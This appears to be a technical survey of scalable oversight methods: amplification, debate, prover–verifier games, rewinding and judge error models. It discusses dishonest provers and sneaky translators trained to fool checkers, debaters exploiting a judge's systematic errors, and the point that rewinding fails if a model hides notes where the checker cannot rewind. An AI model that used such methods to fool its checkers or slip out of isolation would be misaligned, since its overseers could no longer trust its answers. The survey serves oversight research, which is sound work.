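| Expression evaluation | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions that refer to each other? | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | 20,000 |
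| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network with 64 points and 128 one-way links? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all six-bit strings that match a pattern? | 10,000 |

To apply the reshuffling 62 times, for example, the algorithm splits the question into where the item is after 31 repetitions and where an item starting in that place would be after another 31. Ordinary supervised learning from correct answers, used as the comparison, needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned the tasks in almost as few training steps, with about twice the computation per question, and got correct answers to full-size questions only through the splits.

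This is good evidence that the loop can be stable even though X is learning from a target that keeps moving. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether humans can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn such splits. They also chose D so that every sub-question had a reasonable chance of appearing in training. For real tasks, the designer would have to construct such a distribution. This is a coverage condition like those in offline learning, but it applies to questions instead of answers.

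Later experiments have tested parts of the idea. In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize books by summarizing passages and then the summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the book. The books were split into passages mechanically. For about 5% of the books, the results matched the average quality of human-written summaries. *EnsemW2S* (2024) borrows the idea of combining weak helpers, but no person splits the task. It trains several weak models on human-level problems, merges their predictions token by token, and uses the result to supervise a stronger model. The stronger model then did better on harder problems.

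In recursive reward modeling, a related proposal from 2018, the person uses assistants to evaluate an agent's work instead of answering the question herself. Developers train a reward model on her evaluations, then train an agent to score well on it, and that agent can assist in the next round. For the research agent, an assistant trained to check statistics would help the expert rate a paper. She would no longer need to know how to write the paper, but reinforcement learning would reward the agent for papers whose flaws she and her assistants miss.

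### What the method could reach with perfect models

Evan Hubinger compares these proposals in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumes that the person can solve only problems in P, that she can query the model during training, and that the model has unlimited computing power. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in that class, she has a strategy that makes any model with the best possible training score answer correctly. Her part of the strategy must take polynomial time, but the model's part may take far longer.

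In imitation, the model gets the best possible score only if it answers every question exactly as the person would with its help. Hubinger reaches PSPACE with weak HCH by having the person simulate a computation that uses little memory. Given the memory contents, she works out one step by hand and asks the model for the final result starting from the new contents. If the model is right whenever k steps remain, it is also right when k + 1 remain, so by induction it is right from the start.

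An exponentially long computation may use more memory than she can read, so this strategy fails for EXP. On July 22, 2020, Hubinger published a better one, in which she asks about one memory cell at a time. To find the machine's state and the symbol it is reading at step i, she asks for its state and symbol at step i − 1 and for the symbols on either side, then applies the machine's rule. Every question stays short because even a step number as large as 2<sup>1000</sup> takes only 1,001 binary digits to write. Weak HCH therefore accesses EXP. With pointers, she can handle a memory of any size, so strong HCH accesses R, the class of all problems that a computer program can solve in finite time.

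| Proposal | Hubinger's lower bound |
|---|---|
| Plain imitation of the person | P |
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Weak HCH, recursive reward modeling | EXP |
| Market making | EXP, or R with pointers |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP |
| Strong HCH | R |

In market making, one model predicts what the person will conclude, and another looks for arguments that would change it. Training ends when no argument can change the prediction. The person is supposed to read whatever the second model finds, so the final prediction should already account for every such argument.

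The table is not a ranking of safety. EXP provably contains problems outside P, so no efficient machine can be the perfect model in these proofs. A commenter on Hubinger's post concluded that safety arguments about perfect models don't apply to any model that developers could build. Hubinger largely agreed, but replied that developers need additional guarantees for models that fall short of the optimum. The EXP proof shows why such guarantees are hard to get. The final answer in that proof depends on a chain of up to exponentially many earlier answers, and a wrong one can change every answer after it. Amplification has no participant with an incentive to find the wrong answer, as Bob would have in a debate.

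### How errors grow

In the 2018 experiments, X was always less accurate than the system it imitated. That system was slightly less accurate on harder questions than X was on the easier questions they depended on, because answering each harder question took several correct answers from X.

If n delegated steps each fail independently with probability e, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>, which can rise quickly as n grows.

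| Failure rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

In the tree with 1.1 billion people, keeping the chance of any failure below 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 110 billion per person. Distillation reduces the work of running the tree but keeps its errors. If each split and each reading in the count of 1,024 studies has an independent 0.1% chance of adding a mistake, the 2,047 steps have an 87% chance of producing at least one.

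As in debate, how much one mistake matters depends on how stable the argument is. A single mistake invalidates a proof but doesn't overturn a conclusion supported by a clear majority of studies. Errors also do more harm near the top of the tree. Ought points out that if the first person splits the question badly, the final answer will be wrong however good the rest of the work is.

The standard remedy is to repeat each step. With three independent copies and a majority vote, the error rate falls from e to 3e² − 2e³. A 1% rate becomes 0.03%, and the chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps drops from near certainty to 26%. With five copies, that chance is 1%. The personal research note *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* describes an experiment called MAKER, in which a system that used voting among language-model samples completed more than a million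 steps without an error. According to the note, a program could verify the steps in that task.

Voting works much less well if the copies make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from questions that mislead every copy. Then no number of copies gets the rate below 0.5%, and the chance of a failure in 1,000 steps stays above 99%. Copies of one model, trained on one person's decisions, are likely to share mistakes. A later section covers how often judges do. On questions where each copy is wrong more often than right, voting raises the error rate, for example from 60% to 65%.

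Majority voting also assumes that right answers look alike. Three correct counts will match, but three good transit plans won't, so someone has to compare them, and that person can make mistakes too. John von Neumann studied this problem for machines built from unreliable parts. If the part that takes the vote fails at least one time in six, three-way voting can't lower the error rate. Ought suggests keeping every intermediate answer open to revision, so that when a later worker corrects one, the program marks everything that relied on it as out of date. This can repair a mistake only if someone notices it.

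### Whether hard questions split

Everything so far assumes that a person can split the question. Christiano and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy, by 10% for instance, even if the team is very inefficient. The copies can work one after another, and unlike employees they have no careers or rivalries. The researchers point out that human organizations outperform individuals in many fields despite these problems.

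In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky imagines people who know arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop working when the day ends. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. None of them would ever understand calculus. They could mechanically run a program that did, but then the program would be doing the thinking. Christiano's proposal needs a short time limit because it relies on many recorded examples of people working, which would be impractical to collect if each took a month.

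Christiano replied that experiments should settle this and that he expected decomposition to work on tasks that looked even harder to him. Other critics accept that markets and production lines divide a great deal of work successfully, but they object that amplification needs nearly every sub-question to split, at every level, and that a single exception can ruin the answer. Barnes and Christiano found some evidence for this objection when they studied physics experts, who often couldn't break down their reasons for a layperson.

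The literature question is an easy case, because the studies hardly depend on each other and the next level needs only a count. The hard cases are those where the useful intermediate result is a new concept that someone has to understand before they can ask the next question. Pointers let people pass on long texts without reading them, but they don't help a person who has to understand the text.

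### Whether the limit deserves trust

Yudkowsky argues that even if the questions do split, a system of well-meaning parts can still do harm. He compares it to the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding them. The room as a whole may know Chinese, but the man inside cannot even use it to express his own taste in restaurants. Similarly, if no copy understands the plan, the copies' good intentions have no influence on it.

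Christiano agrees that people could unknowingly carry out a harmful search, for example by testing message after message until one wins their approval. He answers that systems go wrong because of specific optimization pressures, so he wants to start with weak agents that lack those pressures and combine them in ways that add none. He says the disagreement over whether this restriction leaves enough capability is about how far cognitive work can be split.

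Ought describes meta-execution, a defense against dangerous messages. A message arrives as pointers to its words and letters, and many people each examine a small piece and decide together what to do. Nobody sees enough of a manipulative text to be manipulated by it. But this requires splitting tasks even more finely, and critics already doubt that coarser splits work. Christiano noted this tension in his original post, writing that a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect her interests.

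A more basic difficulty is that amplification has no outside check. AlphaGo, which learned Go by repeatedly searching ahead and training on the results, could always check who had won. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if we instead took a network whose moves improve for a while as it runs longer, trained another network to imitate the improved version, and repeated the process. Nothing in it measures whether the networks are still getting better at Go. Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expects people to converge on answers that are good enough. If they don't, HCH is still a well-defined standard, but a model that meets it perfectly gives bad answers.

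### What distillation can lose

Yudkowsky finds imitation the most attractive part of the proposal. Training by reward can only check properties that someone knows how to test, so a program that solves a Rubik's Cube gets full reward even if it also makes the computer's memory emit mobile-phone signals. An exact copy of a decent person would have no hidden behavior of this kind, because the person has none.

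However, he thinks imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. Playing Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shūsaku that a scholar can't tell the difference takes more skill than beating him. Whether an inexact copy is safe depends on how it differs from the person. If it behaves like a slightly less intelligent version of her, little is lost. If we know only that people can't tell it from her, it may differ in any way they can't detect.

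Christiano doesn't expect exact imitation either. He proposes that a stronger system oversee the weaker one, with access to the weaker one's internal workings. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the amplified system, Amp(M), checks the model M whenever M's training target changes. Each overseer is a person with multiple copies of M, so it should understand more than M does.

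Average accuracy can't replace this check. If a model matches the amplified system on 99.9% of questions from D, its errors may still be on the questions that matter most. Because the model doesn't have to reason through the same steps, the recorded splits don't show where the errors are. The check also depends on splitting, because if a person with many copies of M can't reason better than M alone, Amp(M) has no advantage in finding M's errors.

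## Prover–verifier games: a single prover and a checker

In amplification, a person and her assistants check a model, and together they have to understand more than it does. In an interactive proof, the checker can be far weaker than the system it checks. A strong system, the prover, makes a claim. The checker, which most papers call the verifier, asks partly random questions and then accepts or rejects the claim. Completeness means the same as in debate, but soundness has to hold against every prover, however powerful, without an honest Bob to help the checker.

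*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example. A prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabeling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one network at random, relabels its points at random, and asks the prover which network it started from. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same network under different labels, the relabeled copy gives no information about the choice, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. The chance that a false claim passes 23 rounds is about one in 8.4 million.

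IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs. Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, shows that one prover can convince an efficient checker of every true statement in PSPACE. Debate with two perfect players can decide the same class of problems, so the second debater seems unnecessary.

### Why a human judge breaks the theorem

The proof of Shamir's theorem turns logical statements into arithmetic. A small case of the counting problem shows how this works and where it fails. Suppose there are only four studies, labeled (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and f(x, y) is 1 if study (x, y) is good and 0 if it is not. Only (1,0) is bad, so the true count of good studies is three, and f(x, y) = 1 − x + xy for all four studies. A dishonest prover claims that the count is four. Both sides calculate modulo 101, so there are only 101 different numbers.

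1. The prover sends a formula g(x) that should equal f(x, 0) + f(x, 1), which is 2 − x. The checker tests whether g(0) + g(1) matches the claimed count. To defend a count of four, the prover has to send a different line, such as g(x) = 2.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 7. Two different lines agree at no more than one point, so the prover's value there is almost certainly wrong. Here it is 2 instead of −5.
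3. The prover sends a line that should equal f(7, y), and its values at 0 and 1 have to add up to 2. The true line, −6 + 7y, gives −5, so the prover has to lie again.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 5, calculates f(7, 5) = 29 from the formula, and compares it with the prover's line.

The checker misses the lie with probability at most 2/101, and a larger prime makes this bound as small as the checker likes. With a million studies, the exchange takes 20 rounds and the checker still evaluates f only once.

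A person can't do the last step, because there is no study (7, 5) for the expert to read. If f is only a record of her verdicts, its value at (7, 5) is 24 times the first verdict, minus 30 times the second, minus 28 times the third, plus 35 times the fourth. The checker would need all four verdicts, so the proof saves the expert no reading.

A theorem relativizes if it still holds when every party can query the same black box. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. If the black box gives random answers, with probability one there are problems that a machine with polynomial memory can solve using the box but that no single prover can prove to an efficient checker. The debate theorem does relativize, because the judge asks H only ordinary questions.

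The general difficulty doesn't depend on Shamir's method. Suppose the agent claims that all 99 studies are good, but one is bad. The agent can answer every question as if that study were good without contradicting anything the checker already knows. A checker who reads ten studies finds the bad one about 10% of the time. *How to Avoid Debate* cites a general proof of this kind by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. An opponent who has read everything can name the bad study, so the judge needs to read only that one. This is Geoffrey Irving's argument for using two opponents. UK AISI's alignment team holds that, to be relevant to AI safety, "an interactive proof result must relativize".

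### Spot checks when the conclusion tolerates errors

A second system helps only if it is about as capable as the first and has an incentive to expose its false claims. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi doubt that developers can count on this. They look instead for kinds of questions that need only one prover, such as robust questions. A procedure M is ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of H's answers never changes its verdict. Their most efficient proof for such questions has three steps.

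1. The prover runs M in full and writes down every question to H with its answer. It sends the checker a hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the list, so the prover can later reveal single entries but can't change them.
2. The prover shows, with an existing kind of cryptographic proof, that M reaches the claimed verdict if the listed answers are right. This statement no longer contains a black box, because the answers are now ordinary data.
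3. The checker asks to see 2/ε random entries and puts those questions to the real H.

If the claim is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong, since fewer errors could not have changed the verdict. The chance that all 2/ε sampled entries are right is below (1 − ε)<sup>2/ε</sup>, which is at most 13.5%. For ε = 1%, H rules on 200 entries, whether the list has a million or a billion. Repeating the procedure lowers the chance of error further.

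The research agent with 99 studies can send the whole list of verdicts, so it doesn't need cryptography. If 33 studies are good, the agent has to misreport at least 17 to claim that a majority are good, and a checker who does 17 random readings misses all of the misreported studies about 4% of the time. If 49 are good, the agent has to misreport just one, and the checker finds it only 16% of the time with 17 readings.

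Robustness here is an assumption about the true answers, which nobody knows in advance, and if it fails, the checker may accept a false claim. Li and colleagues instead measure sensitivity in the answers Alice reports. She then loses if her argument is fragile, even when her conclusion is true, but this is safer than accepting a false claim. A checker of majority votes can get the same protection by accepting only lists with a wide margin. Bob's role in the October protocol requires no knowledge of the studies, so a checker able to do his calculation could replace him and turn the debate into a proof with one prover.

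Chen, Kalai and Xi also treat black boxes whose answers follow a polynomial of limited degree, for which a single query is enough. The prover commits to two polynomials, one encoding the questions and one the answers, and the checker compares them with the black box at a random point. If any answer is wrong, the comparison can succeed at only a small fraction of points. But the random point is usually something like study (7, 5), so the black box has to answer questions that don't exist. Someone trustworthy can extend a database by calculating the extra values, but an expert cannot answer such questions.

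Both proofs also require someone to write M out in full before the exchange begins, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice split the question during the exchange. Chen, Kalai and Xi list tasks for which the checker has no description of the procedure as an open problem. Many tasks for which developers would want superhuman systems are of this kind.

### Asking the same prover twice

The proofs that rely on hashes are sound only against provers with limited computing power. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit by relying on developers' control of the machine that runs the model. Once the checker has worked out its list, it saves the prover's state. For each entry, it restores that state and asks for the entry alone. The prover's answer can't depend on the other questions, because the state was saved before any were asked. Cross-examination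 in debate uses copies of Alice for the same reason.

This holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, as long as restoring the state erases everything the prover learned. Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if a dishonest prover can store notes anywhere the checker doesn't rewind. For a model with access to files or a network, the guarantee therefore depends on how well the developers have isolated the model.

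They tested the protocol with the six-pixel digit classifier that had judged Irving and colleagues' debates about images. The computations queried this judge between 256 and about 67 million times. The checker queried it a median of about 76 times, with a chance below one in a trillion of accepting a false result. After a one-time preparation step, the checker was faster than direct calculation for computations with about seven million queries or more, and it took an eighth as long at the largest size. Plain random sampling reaches that error rate with 76 queries only if a dishonest prover has to change about 30% of the answers, so these results are for very robust computations.

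### Every prover, or the average question

The word "soundness" covers two promises of very different strength. For a false claim x, a prover P and an error limit s, the strong version is

for every x and every P: Pr[the checker accepts x from P] ≤ s.

The weak version fixes one prover, usually the one training produced, and averages over questions from μ. It allows the checker to accept every false claim on some rare topic. It also doesn't apply to other provers, including later versions of the same model. Averaging is less dangerous for completeness, because a failure there only means the checker rejects a true claim.

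Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, sort earlier work by this difference. In *Learning to give checkable answers with prover-verifier games* (2021), Anil and colleagues train a prover and a checker together on yes-or-no questions and study when the game's equilibria are valid proof systems. Hammond and Adam-Day extend this work in *Neural interactive proofs* (2024), where they prove that their neural version reaches PSPACE and train the pair to approximate a Stackelberg equilibrium. In *Models that prove their own correctness* (2024), Amit and colleagues keep the checker fixed and train only the prover, whose answers come with interactive proofs.

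| Work | Checker | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues; Hammond and Adam-Day | Learns together with the prover | The checker rejects them if training reaches a suitable equilibrium | The checker accepts them under the same condition |
| Amit and colleagues | Follows fixed rules that a person wrote | The checker rejects them with high probability, whatever the prover does | The checker accepts them as often as the trained model succeeds, on average over questions |
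| *How to Avoid Debate* | Follows a fixed protocol and consults H | The checker rejects them with high probability if the question is robust | An honest prover always succeeds |

With a fixed checker, poor training can reduce completeness but not soundness, because soundness doesn't depend on the model. A badly trained model writes proofs that the checker rejects. However, Amit and colleagues cover only computations that already have interactive proofs, which excludes questions that depend on human judgment.

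A good model can lose a lot of completeness. Shu and colleagues built 100 tasks in which an agent has to prove a true statement to a strict checker, sometimes through many rounds of questions and sometimes with tools such as Lean. Over three runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 62 tasks on average, and on 21 of the 40 that take several rounds. In eight of those 40, it found the right method but still failed, often because it made mistakes in following the protocol. Shu and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one weaker model had failed, so these rates probably understate success on ordinary questions.

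### Training a model to write for a checker

A learned checker can be used on questions where nobody knows how to write rules for checking the answers. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained large models to solve grade-school math problems in a way that a smaller model could check. They trained one prover to write convincing correct solutions and another to write convincing incorrect ones, while the checker learned to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues report that this training also made the solutions easier for people to check under time pressure.

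The training reduced accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained to be checkable solved 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

Kim and Lee separate finding correct answers from making solutions easy to check. They first train a solver to find correct answers and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution to make it easier to check without changing the answer. A sneaky translator is told the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a wrong one. The checker learns from known answers which texts to accept. Kim and Lee prove that at every Stackelberg equilibrium with the checker as leader, the translator keeps the solver's answers, and the checker accepts every correct translation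 and no incorrect solution, whatever its source. The converse also holds.

The theorem's guarantee of soundness against every prover holds only at the end point of a game that includes every possible sneaky translator. Its proof also assumes that one of the candidate checkers makes no errors, which is the main difficulty if the checker has to be weak.

The solver and translators were versions of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the checker was a Qwen2 model about a fifth as large. Both models were small and old by 2026 standards. Kim and Lee used 8,000 math problems to train the translators and another 8,000 to train the checker. In each round, they trained a new checker on texts from all the translators so far, then trained new translators against it. On 1,024 test problems from the same collection, the models scored as follows.

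| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Standard game, in Kim and Lee's version | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so the tax almost disappears. But the last row exaggerates the benefit, because Kirchner and colleagues lost far less with the same kind of game. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their standard prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the loss. They did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the new checker but still succeeded, so the checker was not sound against every prover.

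### When the checker is a person

The theorems of Chen, Kalai and Xi treat the expert's rulings as correct by definition, since M(H) is the standard. Zhang and colleagues study what happens when the checker is a person who sometimes makes mistakes. In their protocol, the reviewer repeatedly picks one detail to check. She rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, accepts it once the passed checks provide enough evidence, and rejects it if she runs out of time.

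The amount of evidence in each passed check depends on how often a false claim would pass it. If the agent reports 66 good studies out of 99, reading one study at random exposes a false claim about one time in four, as in the October protocol. Each pass can then multiply the evidence by 4/3, so the evidence exceeds 100 after 17 passes. Accepting the claim only at that point keeps the chance of accepting a false one below 1%. This bound holds whatever strategy the agent uses and whenever the reviewer stops. Her questions can also depend on the earlier conversation, as long as each round has a probability, fixed beforehand, of including a reference check such as reading a random study.

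If she overlooks a bad study, a lie takes longer to catch. If she rejects a good one, a true claim fails at once, and each additional check is another chance for this to happen. The table assumes that both kinds of error are equally likely and independent.

| Errors per study | Readings needed to limit false acceptance to 1% | Chance that a true claim passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 17 | 92% |
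| 2% | 17 | 71% |
| 5% | 17 | 42% |
| 10% | 19 | 14% |

Small errors barely weaken soundness in this example, but they quickly ruin completeness. Tolerating a few failed checks would help but require more readings. If the checker's errors follow a pattern, which a later section examines, the agent can choose false reports that fit the pattern, and the rates in the table no longer apply.

Splitting a review into smaller checks makes each one easier, which can reduce the checker's errors. Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which a series of small checks meets both error targets and one large check with the same total effort does not. In their matrix multiplication example, five random checks are enough and redoing the calculation is not, but they assumed the figures for mental effort. Splitting does not help if a single flaw makes the claim false. For example, if a conference schedule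 violates one of its 100 requirements, finding the conflict with 99% probability takes 459 random checks, so reading all 100 requirements once would be quicker.

Each application needs its own limits on how often a false claim passes and how often the person errs. Checking a randomly chosen requirement limits how often a false claim about a schedule passes, but nobody has shown how to get such a limit for an argument about economic policy. Zhang and colleagues tested their protocol only with language models in both roles, so they did not measure human error.

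### A checker on unfamiliar questions

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, ran a similar exchange between existing models without training either one. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims. The checker accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the claim it finds weakest, and the exchange lasts up to 12 turns. Sedoc and colleagues then compared the answers that the prover never changed and the checker accepted with all the others. They tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder collection written by experts.

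| Questions | Prover and checker | Share accepted | Accepted answers correct | Other answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

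The same two models that separated right from wrong answers on GPQA did slightly worse than chance on the harder questions. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged the claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess at all. The 7.1-point reversal is modest, about two standard errors if the pair answered the same 513 questions as the strongest pair, so it is safest to treat the verdict as uninformative. The verdict was informative again with the strongest pair, but both the prover and the checker had improved, and the results do not show which improvement mattered more.

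A developer can calculate the gap only by comparing accepted and rejected answers with the correct ones, although Sedoc and colleagues describe the collapse as a warning sign that works without known answers. When nobody knows the correct answers, a checker that has stopped working still accepts and rejects as before.

These experiments used ordinary models as checkers and provers meant to give correct answers, so they are indirect evidence about a checker trained in a game. A game-trained checker has an advantage because the sneaky prover searches for errors that fool it, and the next checker is trained on those errors. This works only on questions with known answers, such as Kim and Lee's math problems. They tested on the same kind of problem, so it is unknown whether a checker trained on easy questions would still reject false proofs on hard ones.

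What a developer can promise about such a checker depends on how much a new prover's output differs from that of the provers in training. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 0.1% of the question-and-proof pairs that training produces. If a new prover writes any given pair at most ten times as often as the training provers did, the checker wrongly accepts at most 1% of the new prover's pairs. If the factor is 1,000, the bound is 100%, and if the new prover writes proofs that never came up in training, there is no bound. This factor is the coverage coefficient from offline learning, with proofs in place of actions.

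A learned checker's guarantee is therefore also a coverage guarantee. The checker can make a weak judge much more useful within its training distribution, but it has no guarantee outside it, because two checkers that agree on every training pair can give opposite verdicts on all other pairs. Soundness that extends to new provers and new questions must come from rules that someone can prove sound, such as Lean's, or from random checks with a trusted H on a question that tolerates errors.

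## How often the judge is wrong, and on which questions

The theorems about debate need no coverage term because they count the judge's rulings on small questions as correct by definition. But experts misread some studies, so a developer who wants true answers, not just answers that agree with M(H), has to know how many and which ones. Both depend on the questions the experts receive, so a guarantee of true answers may still depend on the distribution of questions.

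### Few errors in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) works out what a debate would need if the judge sometimes errs. It models the judge H as a function from each question to a probability distribution over answers. The guarantee is useful only if M(H), the procedure M run with judge H, is safe. M therefore has to query the judge often enough to average out her random errors, and where she is consistently wrong, it has to reach the right verdict by asking her something else.

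The second demand is much harder to meet. Suppose the expert always mistakes a certain flawed way of recruiting survey participants for a sound one. Asking her again produces the same answer. M would instead have to query her about where the researchers found the participants and how many dropped out, then combine her replies under a rule that doesn't repeat her mistake. Whoever writes M would have to know about the mistake beforehand.

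Irving therefore starts from a weaker procedure N, which would be safe if H made no errors, or perhaps only random ones. He then assumes that

Pr<sub>x∼μ</sub>[ H answers x wrongly ] ≤ ε.

Here μ is a distribution over small questions for the judge, not the main questions that the AI system answers. The judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the small questions, and nobody knows which ones. Irving wants an assumption that is plausible in advance, that experiments can verify, and that theorists can use to design a protocol.

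### Letting Bob overwrite the judge

The protocol also lets Bob, who attacks Alice's claim, name a set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ. If the debate reaches a question in that set, he may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

The rule helps when Alice's claim is false and survives only because the expert misjudges certain studies. By assumption, those studies make up at most ε of the questions, so Bob can name exactly those studies and supply the right answers. Alice then loses, as she would with a judge who never erred. But Bob can also abuse the rule to attack a true claim. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

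In the running example, let μ be a random draw from the 99 studies in the field and let ε be 5%, so Bob may overwrite four rulings. If 66 studies are good, Alice's claim that a majority are good survives even if the expert has wrongly rejected four good studies herself, because 58 are still ruled good. If only 50 are good, Bob can defeat the claim by overwriting one ruling. Fragile true claims lose here, as they do under the stability condition, but the cause is the judge's errors rather than the debaters' uncertainty.

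Bob's set may cover far more questions than he could write down, so Irving uses the trick from cross-examination. After the debaters have seen the main question, the developers save a copy of Bob, named Cliff. To check whether a small question is in the set, they restore Cliff and ask him. They also ask him random questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject more than he is allowed to.

This requires Cliff to work out the judge's weak points before the debate begins, which could be very hard. Irving suggests building Cliff piece by piece as the debate goes deeper, but he isn't sure how, because different branches of the argument can lead to the same question. He is also unsure how much of the result holds if the debaters have limited computing power. Bob could then name only sets of questions that have an efficient description, and the judge's errors may not form such a set.

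### Natural and induced questions

All of this depends on μ, and Irving describes two very different distributions that a developer might mean. The natural distribution contains the questions people normally receive. The induced distribution contains the questions that reach the judge once trained debaters choose what to ask. He warns that debaters might concentrate on strange questions that hardly ever come up in ordinary life, and that most of these could be among the small fraction that people get wrong.

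Suppose ε is 1%. Out of 10,000 natural questions about studies, the expert gets 100 wrong, all of them about studies that use one obscure method of filling in missing data. A dishonest Alice learns in training that the expert accepts her claims when they rest on such studies, and soon every debate ends with a question about one. The expert is now wrong every time, although her judgment hasn't changed. The assumption still holds, because she gets 99% of natural questions right.

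The overwrite rule does not resolve this. If the developers measure Bob's allowance against the natural distribution, he can name the whole 1% and overwrite every ruling in every debate. He can then block true claims as well as false ones, and the judge's rulings have no effect. If they measure it against the induced distribution, Bob may overwrite only one ruling in a hundred, but the expert gets all of them wrong, so false claims pass.

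As with a learned checker that meets a new prover, a coverage coefficient limits how much the judge's error rate can grow. If ν is the induced distribution and C is the largest value of ν(x)/μ(x) over all questions x, the judge's error rate on induced questions is at most Cε. With ε = 1% and C = 3, she is wrong at most 3% of the time. In the example, the debaters ask about the obscure method at least 100 times as often as ordinary people do, so C is at least 100 and the bound is at least 100%, which makes it useless. If the debaters ask a kind of question that people never ask, C is infinite and gives no bound.

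Guarantees relative to an idealized judge still depend on a distribution, but of small questions instead of whole answers, which could be a large improvement. Preference data covers a superhuman research report only if raters have judged reports like it. A debate about that report might end with the question of whether one ordinary survey is sound, and experts routinely answer such questions.

The developer also has better access to the distribution than someone doing offline reinforcement learning, who may have only a log and usually can't compute how far a new policy will stray from it. After training debaters, a developer can run them and record every question that reaches the judge. Irving notes that the induced distribution is therefore always known, whereas the natural one may not be. The developer could draw 300 of these questions and give each one to a panel of specialists for a week.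 If the panel never disagreed with the judge, her error rate on induced questions would be below 1% with 95% confidence, provided the panel was right. This result would no longer apply once further training changed what the debaters ask.

The rules of the debate can also limit C. In the October protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob has to pick a study at random from those Alice says are good. If she says 66 of the 99 studies are good, each of those has a 1/66 chance of being picked, compared with 1/99 in a random draw from the whole field, so C is 1.5. An expert who misjudges two of the 99 studies is then wrong in at most about 3% of debates. This works because the list of studies is fixed. If Alice writes the sub-claims herself, she can write them to suit the judge's weaknesses.

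### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI safety, asked Irving how anyone would choose ε. He argued that experiments can't verify a value of ε because, for many of the questions we would want the judge to answer, we have no correct answers to compare hers with.

Irving gave two replies. Developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams with more expertise and time. If they also know μ, which he says is hard, they can compare the judge with such a team. Otherwise, they can pick a field in which they want results, raise ε until the system stops making progress there, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing".

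The first reply works for errors that come from haste or inexperience, but not for errors that the team shares with the judge. A group of safety researchers with plenty of time may still be too hopeful about a new safety method that they all want to succeed. The second reply sets ε to the largest value at which the system remains useful. Because it doesn't measure the judge's error rate, the true rate could be far higher than ε.

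Dai also offered a pessimistic analogy, in which the judge is a black box that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. If the developers measure errors against all possible programs, the programs relevant to this debate are a tiny fraction. Bob can overwrite the judge's answers about all of them, so Alice loses unless she can prove her answer without the judge. Dai asked whether Bob sees the question before choosing which answers to overwrite. In the version with Cliff he does, because the question comes first. Irving's reply to Dai did not address the analogy.

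In the research agent example, suppose μ is a random draw from a million studies in all fields and ε is 1%. Bob may then overwrite 10,000 rulings, more than enough to cover all 99 studies in the debate. For the claim about 66 good studies to survive, he must be limited to 16 overwrites, so ε can be at most 0.0016%. That would mean assuming that experts misjudge at most 16 studies in a million, which is implausible. Restricting μ to the 99 studies avoids the problem, but then the developers need to know the expert's error rate in that one small field.

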